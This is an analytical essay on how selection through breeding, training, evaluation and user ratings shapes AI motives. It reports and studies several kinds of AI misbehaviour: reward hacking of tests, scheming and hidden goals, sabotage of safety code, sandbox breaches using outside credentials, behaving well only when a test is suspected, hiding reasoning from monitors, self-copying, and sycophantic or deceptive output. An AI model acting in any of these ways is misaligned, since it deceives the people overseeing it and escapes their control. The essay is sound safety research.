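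Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks this is essentially the distinction that he and Friederich had drawn. He discusses two of the paper's examples. Tierra is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and it has produced parasites and evolutionary arms races. It is an ecosystem, though a safely contained one. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of programs that write code, uses a language model to modify one of them, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors see it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that people chose the programming tests that determine which programs reproduce, so the process still counts as breeding.

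The two sides also disagree about whether people can keep control of what they breed. Müller and colleagues argue that farmers select animals and plants for traits that don't make them harder to control, such as the taste of milk, while developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make them harder to control. Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades without this happening. But a chess computer can only choose moves in a game, so it is weak evidence about systems that write software and use computers, which have far more ways to avoid control.

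Another objection is that a company may select for docility, but if anyone can download its model's weights, other people can modify and copy the model for different purposes. Boudry compares these people to the thousands of farmers who bred medieval crops, and argues that breeders with varied aims are less likely to produce one selfish type everywhere. That is plausible if their aims do vary. If nearly all of them want a system that keeps users engaged, the same side effects could still appear in many places. A single careless or malicious breeder could also release a system that can spread by itself.

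In a PNAS commentary that condensed his arguments, Boudry called the paper's assessment of how close we are to dangerous evolution "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that developers will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, but 100 million uses would produce about 100 failures.

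Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. They did, but a dog that bites without warning is one animal, whereas a company may run millions of copies of a model with the same rare fault.

They also disagree about deception. The reply argues that an AI system could use deception to gain leverage over people and might eventually use it to reproduce. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. In biology, a deceptive gene leaves more copies if the deception works, but he argues that once a company has released a language model, the model's further spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone. This overlooks the period before release. If a company tests a model before deciding whether to release it or build on it, fooling the testers could affect what later models are like.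 Boudry's other answer is stronger. Developers train against deception when they discover it, so detected deception probably lowers a model's fitness.

Müller and colleagues think the possible harm is serious enough to justify regulation before the science is settled. Their main recommendation, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that people must keep complete and centralised control of AI reproduction. Incomplete control could be worse than it looks, because the systems that escaped it would be the ones that multiplied, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. Boudry objects that precaution does harm when it delays useful technology, but he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves.

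Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose checking whether an AI system, together with the software around it, has five properties:

- It can replicate or start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or other parts persist and pass to later versions.
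- It has ways of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code.
- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, user engagement or success at evading detection.
- It has access to an environment, for example through a web browser or cloud computing.

They also want developers of high-impact systems to record which version descended from which, and to stop systems from acquiring computing resources or deploying themselves without supervision. These are mostly yes-or-no rules, but whether a trait spreads depends on rates of copying and retention. With enough of these descent records, researchers could measure how often a trait carries over and whether versions that have it leave more descendants.

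### Evidence on self-copying

An ecosystem scenario requires AI systems that can reproduce without people. Müller and colleagues cite experiments published in 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which language models made unauthorised copies by exploiting security weaknesses. Müller and colleagues don't regard this copying as evolution yet, but they think it makes the move to an ecosystem possible.

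Such experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but natural selection also requires the copies to vary. The copies would also have to find computing power and avoid deletion long enough to make further copies.

Suppose each escaped copy makes an average of 0.9 new copies before someone deletes it. A population of 100 will eventually die out, but it will make about 900 more copies first. If each new copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a change that raises the average above one, there is about a 9% chance that such a variant appears before the population dies out. The variant might still be deleted before it spreads. The example shows why a shrinking population could be dangerous if its copies vary, and why a single exact copy is much less dangerous.

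A history of domestication might slow this process. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that have returned to the wild, explains that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive without people, though many have done so anyway. An escaped AI system might likewise start with habits its developers trained into it, such as stopping when asked. Those habits would disappear only if copies without them spread faster or if copying errors gradually destroyed them.

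Boudry thinks feral AI is likely at some point but would probably lead to an arms race rather than the end of the world. He points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that decades of computer viruses haven't caused a lasting catastrophe. The comparison with computer viruses is only partly reassuring, because most of them don't mutate and they can't redesign themselves in response to a defence, which a capable AI system might be able to do. But defenders would also have capable AI systems, and probably far more computing power.

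### Convergence on what hardware needs

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who write about the limits of controlling AI, go further than Hendrycks. They consider a future in which AI systems run their own mines, factories and power stations and no longer need people. They predict that these systems would drift towards whatever their hardware needs to persist and multiply, regardless of the goals their designers gave them. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material the systems are made of. Machines don't need breathable air or mild temperatures, so the drift could eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for us.

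We can identify each part of a survival argument here:

1. Variation: components wear out or differ slightly when they leave the factory, and systems that learn keep changing their code.
2. Retention: software copies almost perfectly, and factories reuse designs that work.
3. Feedback: code or components with effects that help them persist or multiply become more common, even if nobody intended those effects.

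For example, a change to a factory's control software might make the factory release more heat but produce more chips. If some of those chips went into new factories running the changed software, the change would spread because of its effect on production. This would satisfy Elster's requirement of a feedback loop.

*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* argues that AI systems are subject to natural selection even if they are intelligent enough to notice such changes and correct them. A programmer who uses evolution as an algorithm can replace it with a better one, but no one can replace evolution in the physical world. However sophisticated an AI system is, its code exists in physical form, and the code that ends up existing more is the code that selection has favoured.

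That answer shows that selection can't be abolished, but not that it would be strong enough to matter. Error correction can overcome a small advantage without being perfect. Suppose an unwanted variant leaves 5% more copies than the original in each generation. If error correction removes 5% of those copies, the variant will slowly decline, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1.

Landry and Ellen's better reply is that no control system could predict or detect all the effects its components have on the world. The system can't correct a harmful variant if it doesn't identify the harm. But a system whose goal was to protect people could measure the temperature and the oxygen in the air, and shut factories down if either moved outside a safe range, without tracing every effect to its source. The argument then depends on whether the part of the system that responds to those measurements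 would change over time. Comparing many stored copies of the code could make such changes extremely rare, though it wouldn't help if the original instructions were wrong.

Hempel's problem of functional equivalents also applies, because hardware needs energy, materials and protection from damage but can get them in many ways. Machines could build sealed and cooled factories instead of changing the climate, or move to places where people don't live. To justify predicting that machines would make the Earth uninhabitable, Landry and Ellen would have to show that variants that did so would spread faster than others. No self-sufficient network of machines exists yet, so nobody can measure how often its components would vary, how much advantage a harmful variant would have or how many of its copies would escape correction.

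## Training as a selection process

In reinforcement learning, developers build the feedback mechanism themselves, and the algorithm strengthens whatever computation produced high-scoring behaviour. A survival argument about training can therefore explain how an effect feeds back to its cause, which Elster found missing in most functional explanations. But we still can't tell from the mechanism alone which motive it will favour, because many motives can produce the same high-scoring behaviour.

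### What a reward changes

Training of this kind makes many small changes to one set of weights, rather than copying good models and deleting bad ones. The variants being selected are therefore computations inside the model, which gain or lose influence over its actions.

Suppose a coding model can finish a task either honestly or by reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the grader was supposed to measure. For example, it might write code that stops the test program early and reports success. Let p be the probability that it hacks, and let θ be a number in its weights that sets this probability, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the average change in θ after one attempt is

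Δθ = α p(1 − p)(H − F),

where α is the size of the learning step, H is the score for a hack and F is the score for a fair attempt. If hacks score higher, θ rises and hacking becomes more common, even if nobody wanted that.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), training barely reinforces behaviour that the model rarely produces. The factor is 0.25 when p is one half but about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand, so learning starts about 250 times more slowly in the second case. If p is one in ten billion and training includes a hundred million attempts, there is a 99% chance that the model never hacks during training, in which case the high score for hacking has no effect.

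The score also applies to the whole attempt, so the algorithm strengthens everything that made that attempt more likely. A habit that turns up equally often in good and bad attempts gains nothing on average, but one that always accompanies success gains as much as the skill that earned the score. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* the habit but selection *for* the skill.

### The behavioural selection model

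In December 2025 the alignment researcher Alex Mallen published *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which treats training as selection among such computations, which Mallen calls cognitive patterns. One such pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions would change without it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result, such as gaining power over the world or just closing every open bracket. Mallen uses these terms to describe behaviour and does not claim that a model contains separate parts for beliefs and goals.

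The prediction rests on two claims. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it leads to causes the pattern to be selected. Some patterns are also more likely than others for reasons unrelated to their effects on selection.

Mallen illustrates the idea with a causal graph for a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate AI model that grades the answer. The main path through the graph runs like this:

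> actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after release → long-run results, such as power or paperclips

To judge a motive's fitness, we place it on the graph and ask whether a competent agent pursuing it would also increase its own influence after release. The answer can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the training log, which records the reward but doesn't affect it. If the agent can edit the log directly, it will do that and gain no influence. If it can raise the number only by passing the tests, it gains as much influence as an agent that wanted to pass them.

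To compare how different motives score, suppose there are ten tests, one of which is faulty and accepts only wrong code. The reward model gives up to five points, one of them only to answers that flatter the reader.

| What the agent wants | Score | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code and an honest report | 9 + 4 = 13 | Much the same as in training |
| A high reward | 10 + 5 = 15 | Look for whatever now determines its score |
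| Influence after release | 10 + 5 = 15 | Protect its position |
| As many paperclips as possible in the long run | 10 + 5 = 15 | Seek power |
| To pass each test, and to please each reader | 10 + 5 = 15 | Depends on which habit the situation triggers |

Mallen sorts the top-scoring motives into three kinds. One kind, fitness-seekers, want to be selected or want something that closely causes selection, such as reward. Developers can tell some fitness-seekers apart with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward will accept, even if it knows that developers will then try to remove this tendency. An agent that wants influence after release will refuse, because accepting could prevent its release.

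Schemers want something that comes after selection. An agent that wants paperclips for the next thousand years needs influence first, so it has a reason to score well now. In practice, a schemer could be slightly less fit than a fitness-seeker, because it might accept a lower score to copy its weights to an outside machine, or get caught after mistaking a trap for a real chance to escape.

The remaining kind is a patchwork of motives, which Mallen calls a kludge. Each motive has to correlate with high scores only in the situations that trigger it, so a patchwork can include fixed rules and routines as well as goals. A patchwork is weak when the model is given a new type of task that none of its habits fit. A general motive such as seeking reward may already produce the right behaviour there, and training then strengthens that motive. But if developers use only a few ways of grading, a few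 habits might be enough.

Flawed grading makes the intended motive the only one in the table that loses points. Developers could repair the faulty test and stop rewarding flattery. They could also change the instructions so that passing a faulty test counts as doing what they asked.

More training of the same sort wouldn't separate the four motives that score 15, because they produce identical behaviour in training and the algorithm responds only to behaviour. But they could lead to very different behaviour once the model is in use. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen compares them to people's appetites for risk, which were all viable among our ancestors but now lead some people to start companies and others to avoid it. For the same reason, Mallen objects to concluding that a model wants reward because it hacks its tests. A patchwork of habits could produce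 the same hacks, and would be much less likely to lead a more capable model to seize control of its own grading.

### What else decides the outcome

Mallen likens selection to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts the odds we started with. For one common form of reinforcement learning, which penalises the model for straying from its starting point, the comparison is exact. If a behaviour has probability q before training and earns a score R, its ideal probability after training is proportional to

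q × e^(R/β),

where a larger β means a heavier penalty for straying.

We can apply this loosely to the motives in the table. Suppose the intended motive has a 90% chance at the start and the other four share the remaining 10%. With β = 2, the intended motive has a 77% chance after training, even though it scores two points less than the others. With β = 0.5, its chance falls to 14%. Either way, the odds among the other four don't change, so a forecaster needs evidence about the starting odds to compare schemers with reward-seekers.

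Pretraining is one source of those odds. Anthropic describes a language model as an author who can write a vast range of characters, including the assistant that users talk to. It calls this the persona selection model. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly adjusts a character that the model already learned from human writing. Mallen agrees that pretraining still strongly affects current models, but expects its relative effect to shrink as developers use more reinforcement learning.

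Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines the argument that simplicity might favour schemers because a schemer can have a very simple goal, which takes up fewer of the network's parameters and leaves more for other work. He doubts that this saves many parameters. Both schemers and honest models need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward to do well in training, so a schemer saves only on how its goal uses those concepts.

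Training that favours speed probably selects against schemers. An agent that only wants reward can work directly on the task, while a schemer has to work out why its distant goal requires a high score and keep checking for chances to escape. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal, and suggests that developers could increase the disadvantage by giving models less time to think.

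The order of events in training matters too. If a model tries a crude hack early on and is penalised for it, it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. Training could also turn a schemer into a different kind of model. If the schemer only pursues reward throughout training, its other motives have no effect on its behaviour and may fade.

Mallen concedes that the model omits advanced AI systems' own reflection on what to value, which may turn out to be the main influence on them. The model also leaves out culture, though much of what people want comes from other people rather than from selection among their ancestors, and AI systems that share memories might pass on motives in a similar way. If a system goes on learning after release, a forecaster also has to specify which moment the prediction is about.

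### Counting schemers

Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25% that an advanced model trained by ordinary methods would be a schemer, provided it pursued goals coherently and understood its own situation. By a schemer he means a model that performs well in training substantially as a way of gaining power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Much of his concern comes from a counting argument. Suppose that training rewards a model for collecting gold coins:

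1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to want gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because each of these gives it a reason to score well now.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that score well.
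4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't fully trust this version, which he calls the strict counting argument. Almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car, but factories can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. He imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each training step can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps would overcome those odds, and a large training run may have over a million.

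He gives more weight to a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well, so without a good reason to think training avoids them all, we should take the possibility seriously. Similarly, if we don't know whether Bob prefers Chinese or Mexican food, his town having ten Chinese restaurants for each Mexican one is some evidence about where he ate, though not conclusive.

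Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would have predicted that neural networks can't learn. Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function could get those 992 right and give any answers to the rest, so the functions that fail on new problems vastly outnumber those that can add. Yet the trained network gave correct answers to problems outside that set.

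Training can also find the functions that fail on new examples. In an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite, researchers trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. These networks were right less than 53% of the time on new examples, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training, with the same possible functions available, reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into "the model schemes" and "it doesn't", the probability of scheming is 50%, but if we count individual goals, it is nearly 100%. They also reject the idea that a mind has a slot for a goal, which training could fill with anything. In their view, a system's goals are just patterns in its behaviour.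 They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Their example defeats the strict argument, much as Thorstad's Dreamland undermines counting the states that an agent might prefer to shutdown, but it weakens the hazy argument less. The addition network was tested on new problems of a familiar kind, and a schemer would do as well on those as an honest model. The example shows that training selects networks that continue a pattern, but not which motive it selects when several would continue the same pattern. Carlsmith similarly argues that learning Bob picked the less common kind of leisure activity shouldn't make us sure he also picked the less common kind of restaurant.

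Researchers trained an agent on video game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. The training had rewarded getting the coin and running right equally, and had produced the unintended aim. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of the training levels largely corrected this. Varied training can therefore separate motives that would otherwise perform equally well, provided developers can create a situation in which the motives lead to different actions. For scheming, the most revealing situation would be a real opportunity to take power, which nobody can safely arrange.

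### The evolution analogy

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use an analogy to human evolution to support a much more confident forecast. The critique *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarises their thesis as the claim that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are more powerful than us, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The analogy uses the earlier example of contraception, where people want something other than what selection favoured, and adds calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy a taste for sugar without providing energy. Training would likewise reward one thing and produce a system that wants another, and the difference would show only when the system had new options.

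Pope thinks this compares training with the wrong process. Natural selection acts on genes, which set up a brain that learns for itself. A human genome has about three billion letters, far too few to specify the strength of each of the brain's trillions of connections. What a person learns dies with them unless they teach it to someone. Training adjusts a network's connections directly and keeps the results, so its closest human counterpart is the learning a brain does during a lifetime, guided by its own reward system.

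This changes the lesson of the examples. On Pope's account, people like ice cream because eating it sets off the brain's reward system. The equivalent mistake in AI would be to reward a model repeatedly for something its developers didn't want. Developers can watch for this mistake, but they don't always prevent it, as reward hacking in real training shows. A lifetime of learning also doesn't make people want whatever sets off their reward system. Many people avoid heroin because they know how pleasant it would be, so Pope's comparison also leaves open what a trained model would want.

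Kaj Sotala, another writer on alignment, objected in 2023 to the idea that evolution aimed at fitness and missed. Selection favours particular traits, such as a taste for sugar where ripe fruit is scarce. Fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours those traits, not a further trait for it to produce. So we can't treat a love of sugar as a failed attempt to make people care about fitness. Our ancestors couldn't have wanted to spread their genes as such, because they didn't know genes existed.

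Reward resembles fitness in that it measures how strongly training reinforces a computation. But the two cases differ because a language model has read about reinforcement learning before its first graded task, so it could want reward from the start. Sotala's point therefore counts against assuming that a model will want reward, but not against the possibility that it might.

The analogy can also support milder forecasts. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, uses the example of hunger. Selection made our ancestors care a great deal about food, which is now fairly cheap in much of the world. If an AI system had unintended preferences that were equally cheap to satisfy, developers could satisfy them and give the system one less reason to resist control.

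Human evolution is good evidence that a selection process can produce minds that don't care about what the process measures. But it is only one case, and nobody can say how typical it is, so it is poor evidence of how far an AI system's preferences would be from ours. Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast requires the stronger conclusion that those preferences would be far from ours.

### One hack with two meanings

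In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment on what else a model learns when training rewards it for hacking. They first trained a pretrained model further on documents that described ways to trick a grader. Then they gave it reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks they knew it could hack. The model learned to hack them, and the researchers also tested it for other kinds of misbehaviour that the training had never rewarded.

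Those results got worse at about the time the model learned to hack. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning showed it planning to hide harmful aims. Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, made it behave well in conversations but left much of the misbehaviour in tasks where it acted on its own. This is roughly what we would expect if the model had a mix of motives, each tied to particular contexts.

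The researchers then repeated the training after adding a line to the instructions that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour in the other tests was 75 to 90% lower than without the line. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

The two versions of the training rewarded the same hacks, so a forecaster who knew only which actions scored well would have predicted the same model both times. One explanation, which fits the persona selection model, is that rewarding forbidden hacks may strengthen the character of a cheater, and in human writing people who cheat against instructions often do other bad things. If the instructions permit the hack, an obedient assistant could also use it.

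In October 2025, Daniel Tan and colleagues found a similar effect in a simpler case. They trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and always in capital letters. When they included an instruction during training that the model always spoke Spanish, and later removed it, the model wrote in English but still in capitals. They suggest that the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training had less to change in the model as a whole.

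A less reassuring explanation is that the model has learned to misbehave only when its instructions resemble those it had in training, in which case tests without such instructions would miss the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) presents evidence that common remedies can hide misbehaviour behind such triggers. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to test inoculated models with many instructions that partly resemble the original line.

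The experiment shows that learning to hack can make a model misbehave more widely. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers had taught the model about hacks beforehand and chosen tasks that could be hacked. Without that preparation, the model might not have tried the hacks often enough for training to reinforce them.

### Selection by evaluation

Mallen thinks that many unwanted motives that do well in training would have trouble passing developers' tests before release. A model that wants reward does well in training but may fail an honest test, and developers who discover a patchwork of hacks can train it away. Schemers and models that want influence after release are harder to catch, because failing the tests would keep them from getting what they want. Repeated testing could also produce a model that has only learned to behave well in tests,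 especially if developers train it on situations very similar to the tests.

The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are hard to interpret for this reason. The news site Help Net Security reported that month that Anthropic had tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

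Mythos 5.2 also responded more often to the possibility that it was being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity for cases where it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version and found that in 96% of runs it considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

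These results have at least three possible explanations. Training may have removed most of the tendency to break out of sandboxes. The tendency may still exist but not show whenever the situation looks like a test. Or the model may have become more cautious in general, perhaps because developers had trained it on similar scenarios. In that case, it would be just as cautious in real use as long as the situation looked familiar.

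Rough arithmetic shows how much the breach rate outside the scenarios affected by suspicion depends on what suspicion does. If suspicion affected behaviour in 43% of the sandbox scenarios and prevented every breach there, all the breaches would have happened in the other 57%, at a rate of 5.4%, still far below the 39% for Mythos 5. But if the model considered the possibility of a test in 96% of scenarios, and merely considering it prevented every breach, the breaches would have come from the other 4%, at a rate of about 78%. The percentages come from different tests, so neither result is an estimate. cheema complains that Anthropic published how often the model was aware of being tested, but little about how far, or in which direction, this changed its behaviour.

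Similar uncertainty surrounds an incident in July 2026, when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AISI test of its hacking skills. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as evidence of a fault even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

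Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. A model that breaks out of a sandbox has shown that it can and sometimes will, but one that stays inside may have no tendency to break out or may have recognised that it was being tested.

Developers could look for other evidence in a model's written reasoning and in records of what it does in use, but AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that these are becoming less reliable. It reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when asked. The tests measured what models can do when instructed, not how often they hide their reasoning unprompted. AISI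 still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour requires long reasoning or is hard to disguise.

If developers drop or retrain the models that monitors catch, weaker monitoring also changes which kinds of misbehaving model remain. Suppose two kinds are equally common, and monitors catch 90% of the first and 30% of the second. After one round, seven-eighths of the remaining misbehaving models are of the second kind. This could happen without any model trying to hide, since some faults are harder to see than others.

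Outside evaluators usually see only the end of this process. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research argues that examining the final version of a model isn't enough, partly because serious risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Earlier access would also help evaluators interpret a passing result, which is weaker evidence if the company tried twenty versions and kept the one that passed than if it tried only one. An evaluator would need to know how many versions failed, what the company changed after each failure, and whether it had already used the final test to guide those changes.

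Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes, and that misbehaviour confined to particular contexts may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Researchers could investigate the first limitation by suppressing a model's internal signs of suspicion and repeating the sandbox test. If the breach rate stayed near 3%, that would suggest that training had removed the tendency. If it rose back towards 39%, that would suggest that the tests had mainly selected for the ability to recognise tests.

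## Selection by users, markets and competing firms

Once a company releases a model, people outside the company influence later models. Users rate answers, customers pay for one model and drop another, and journalists write about a chatbot's strange behaviour. Any of these could complete the kind of feedback loop that Elster required, but they affect later models in different ways and at different speeds.

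### Four paths back to later models

Users select for AI behaviour most directly by rating answers. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in which these ratings became one of several reward signals in training. Training on ratings reinforces whatever made answers popular, whether that was accuracy or flattery. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a trait that users liked could carry over into the next version within two or three months.

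Users also affect which version a company launches. OpenAI lets a small number of them try a candidate model and looks at their ratings, usage and preferences in side-by-side comparisons. If the company launches the candidate, the public gets all of the model's traits, including those nobody measured.

Subscriptions are a slower and vaguer signal. Customers who cancel seldom explain why, so the developer has to guess what they disliked. The next model therefore reflects the developer's theory of what customers want.

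The slowest path is through text that later models are trained on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and later models learned from the posts and articles. A few lines of instructions are now enough to make Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behave like Sydney. A character can spread from one company to another this way, but only when someone trains a new model on the text. This path also favours characters that people write about over models that do their job without attracting attention. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies now usually adjust their products to keep Sydney from emerging, so customers rarely encounter the character even though many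 models can imitate it.

### Training for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated selection through ratings on a small scale. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each message. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

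After training, each model competed against its untrained version on products, candidates and stories it had not seen in training. A 50% win rate would mean that training had made no difference. GPT-4o, a larger model, checked the messages for false or harmful content. In the table, the sales results come from training on the audience's choices alone, and the other results come from the variant that also used comments.

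| Task and model | Contests won | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

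El and Zou tracked five problems in two models, and in nine of the ten cases the problem became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, one pitch for a watch case included a promise of soft silicone, which wasn't in the product description. A post about a bombing gave the number of deaths as 80, when the figure in the news story was at least 78.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3-point gain, misrepresentation rose by only about one pitch in 800, which could easily be chance.

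It is also unclear how much the false claims helped win over the audience. El and Zou report that success and misbehaviour rose together in eight of the ten cases, but each case compares only three versions of a model. Qwen misrepresented products more often without selling any better, and Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* pleasing the audience, and false claims often accompanied it.

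A simulated audience can show that approval from readers who can't check the facts may make a model less truthful, even if nobody wants that. El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from the trained and untrained Llama. These readers preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). Its appeal therefore carried over to human readers, though this result doesn't show whether the false claims contributed to it.

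The simulation leaves out everything that happens after the customer's choice. A real customer who ordered a silicone case and received a plastic one might return it and leave a bad review, and that slower feedback would favour accuracy. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the pressure to tell lies that customers find out about. It may be a better guide to lies that readers seldom discover, such as a slightly inflated death toll.

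### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

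Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, flattery earns more reward when

0.3w > 0.1(1 − w),

which is true whenever w is above one quarter. Raising the weight from 20% to 30% would reverse what training favours, although users and graders judge every answer just as they did before.

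The choice of which version to launch then favoured the same trait. Users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI's automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because users had responded well.

People at OpenAI removed the trait after looking at how the model behaved in use. By Sunday the 27th they had concluded that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users and admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). A user can reward flattery within seconds but may take weeks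 to find out that the impulsive plan it encouraged was bad.

The rollback is consistent with the prediction that user ratings favour sycophancy. It shows that other pressures can override those ratings within days when the sycophancy is obvious, but a milder increase might have gone unnoticed and stayed. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, which should make it less likely to release a sycophantic model again.

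### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Many of these customers missed GPT-4o's warmth, but they weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn.

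Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found two main reasons for the protests. Some users had built GPT-4o into their work, and others had become attached to it as a companion. Lai also found that losing the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the movement's posts by theme. About 15% described people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a slightly larger share discussed OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company.

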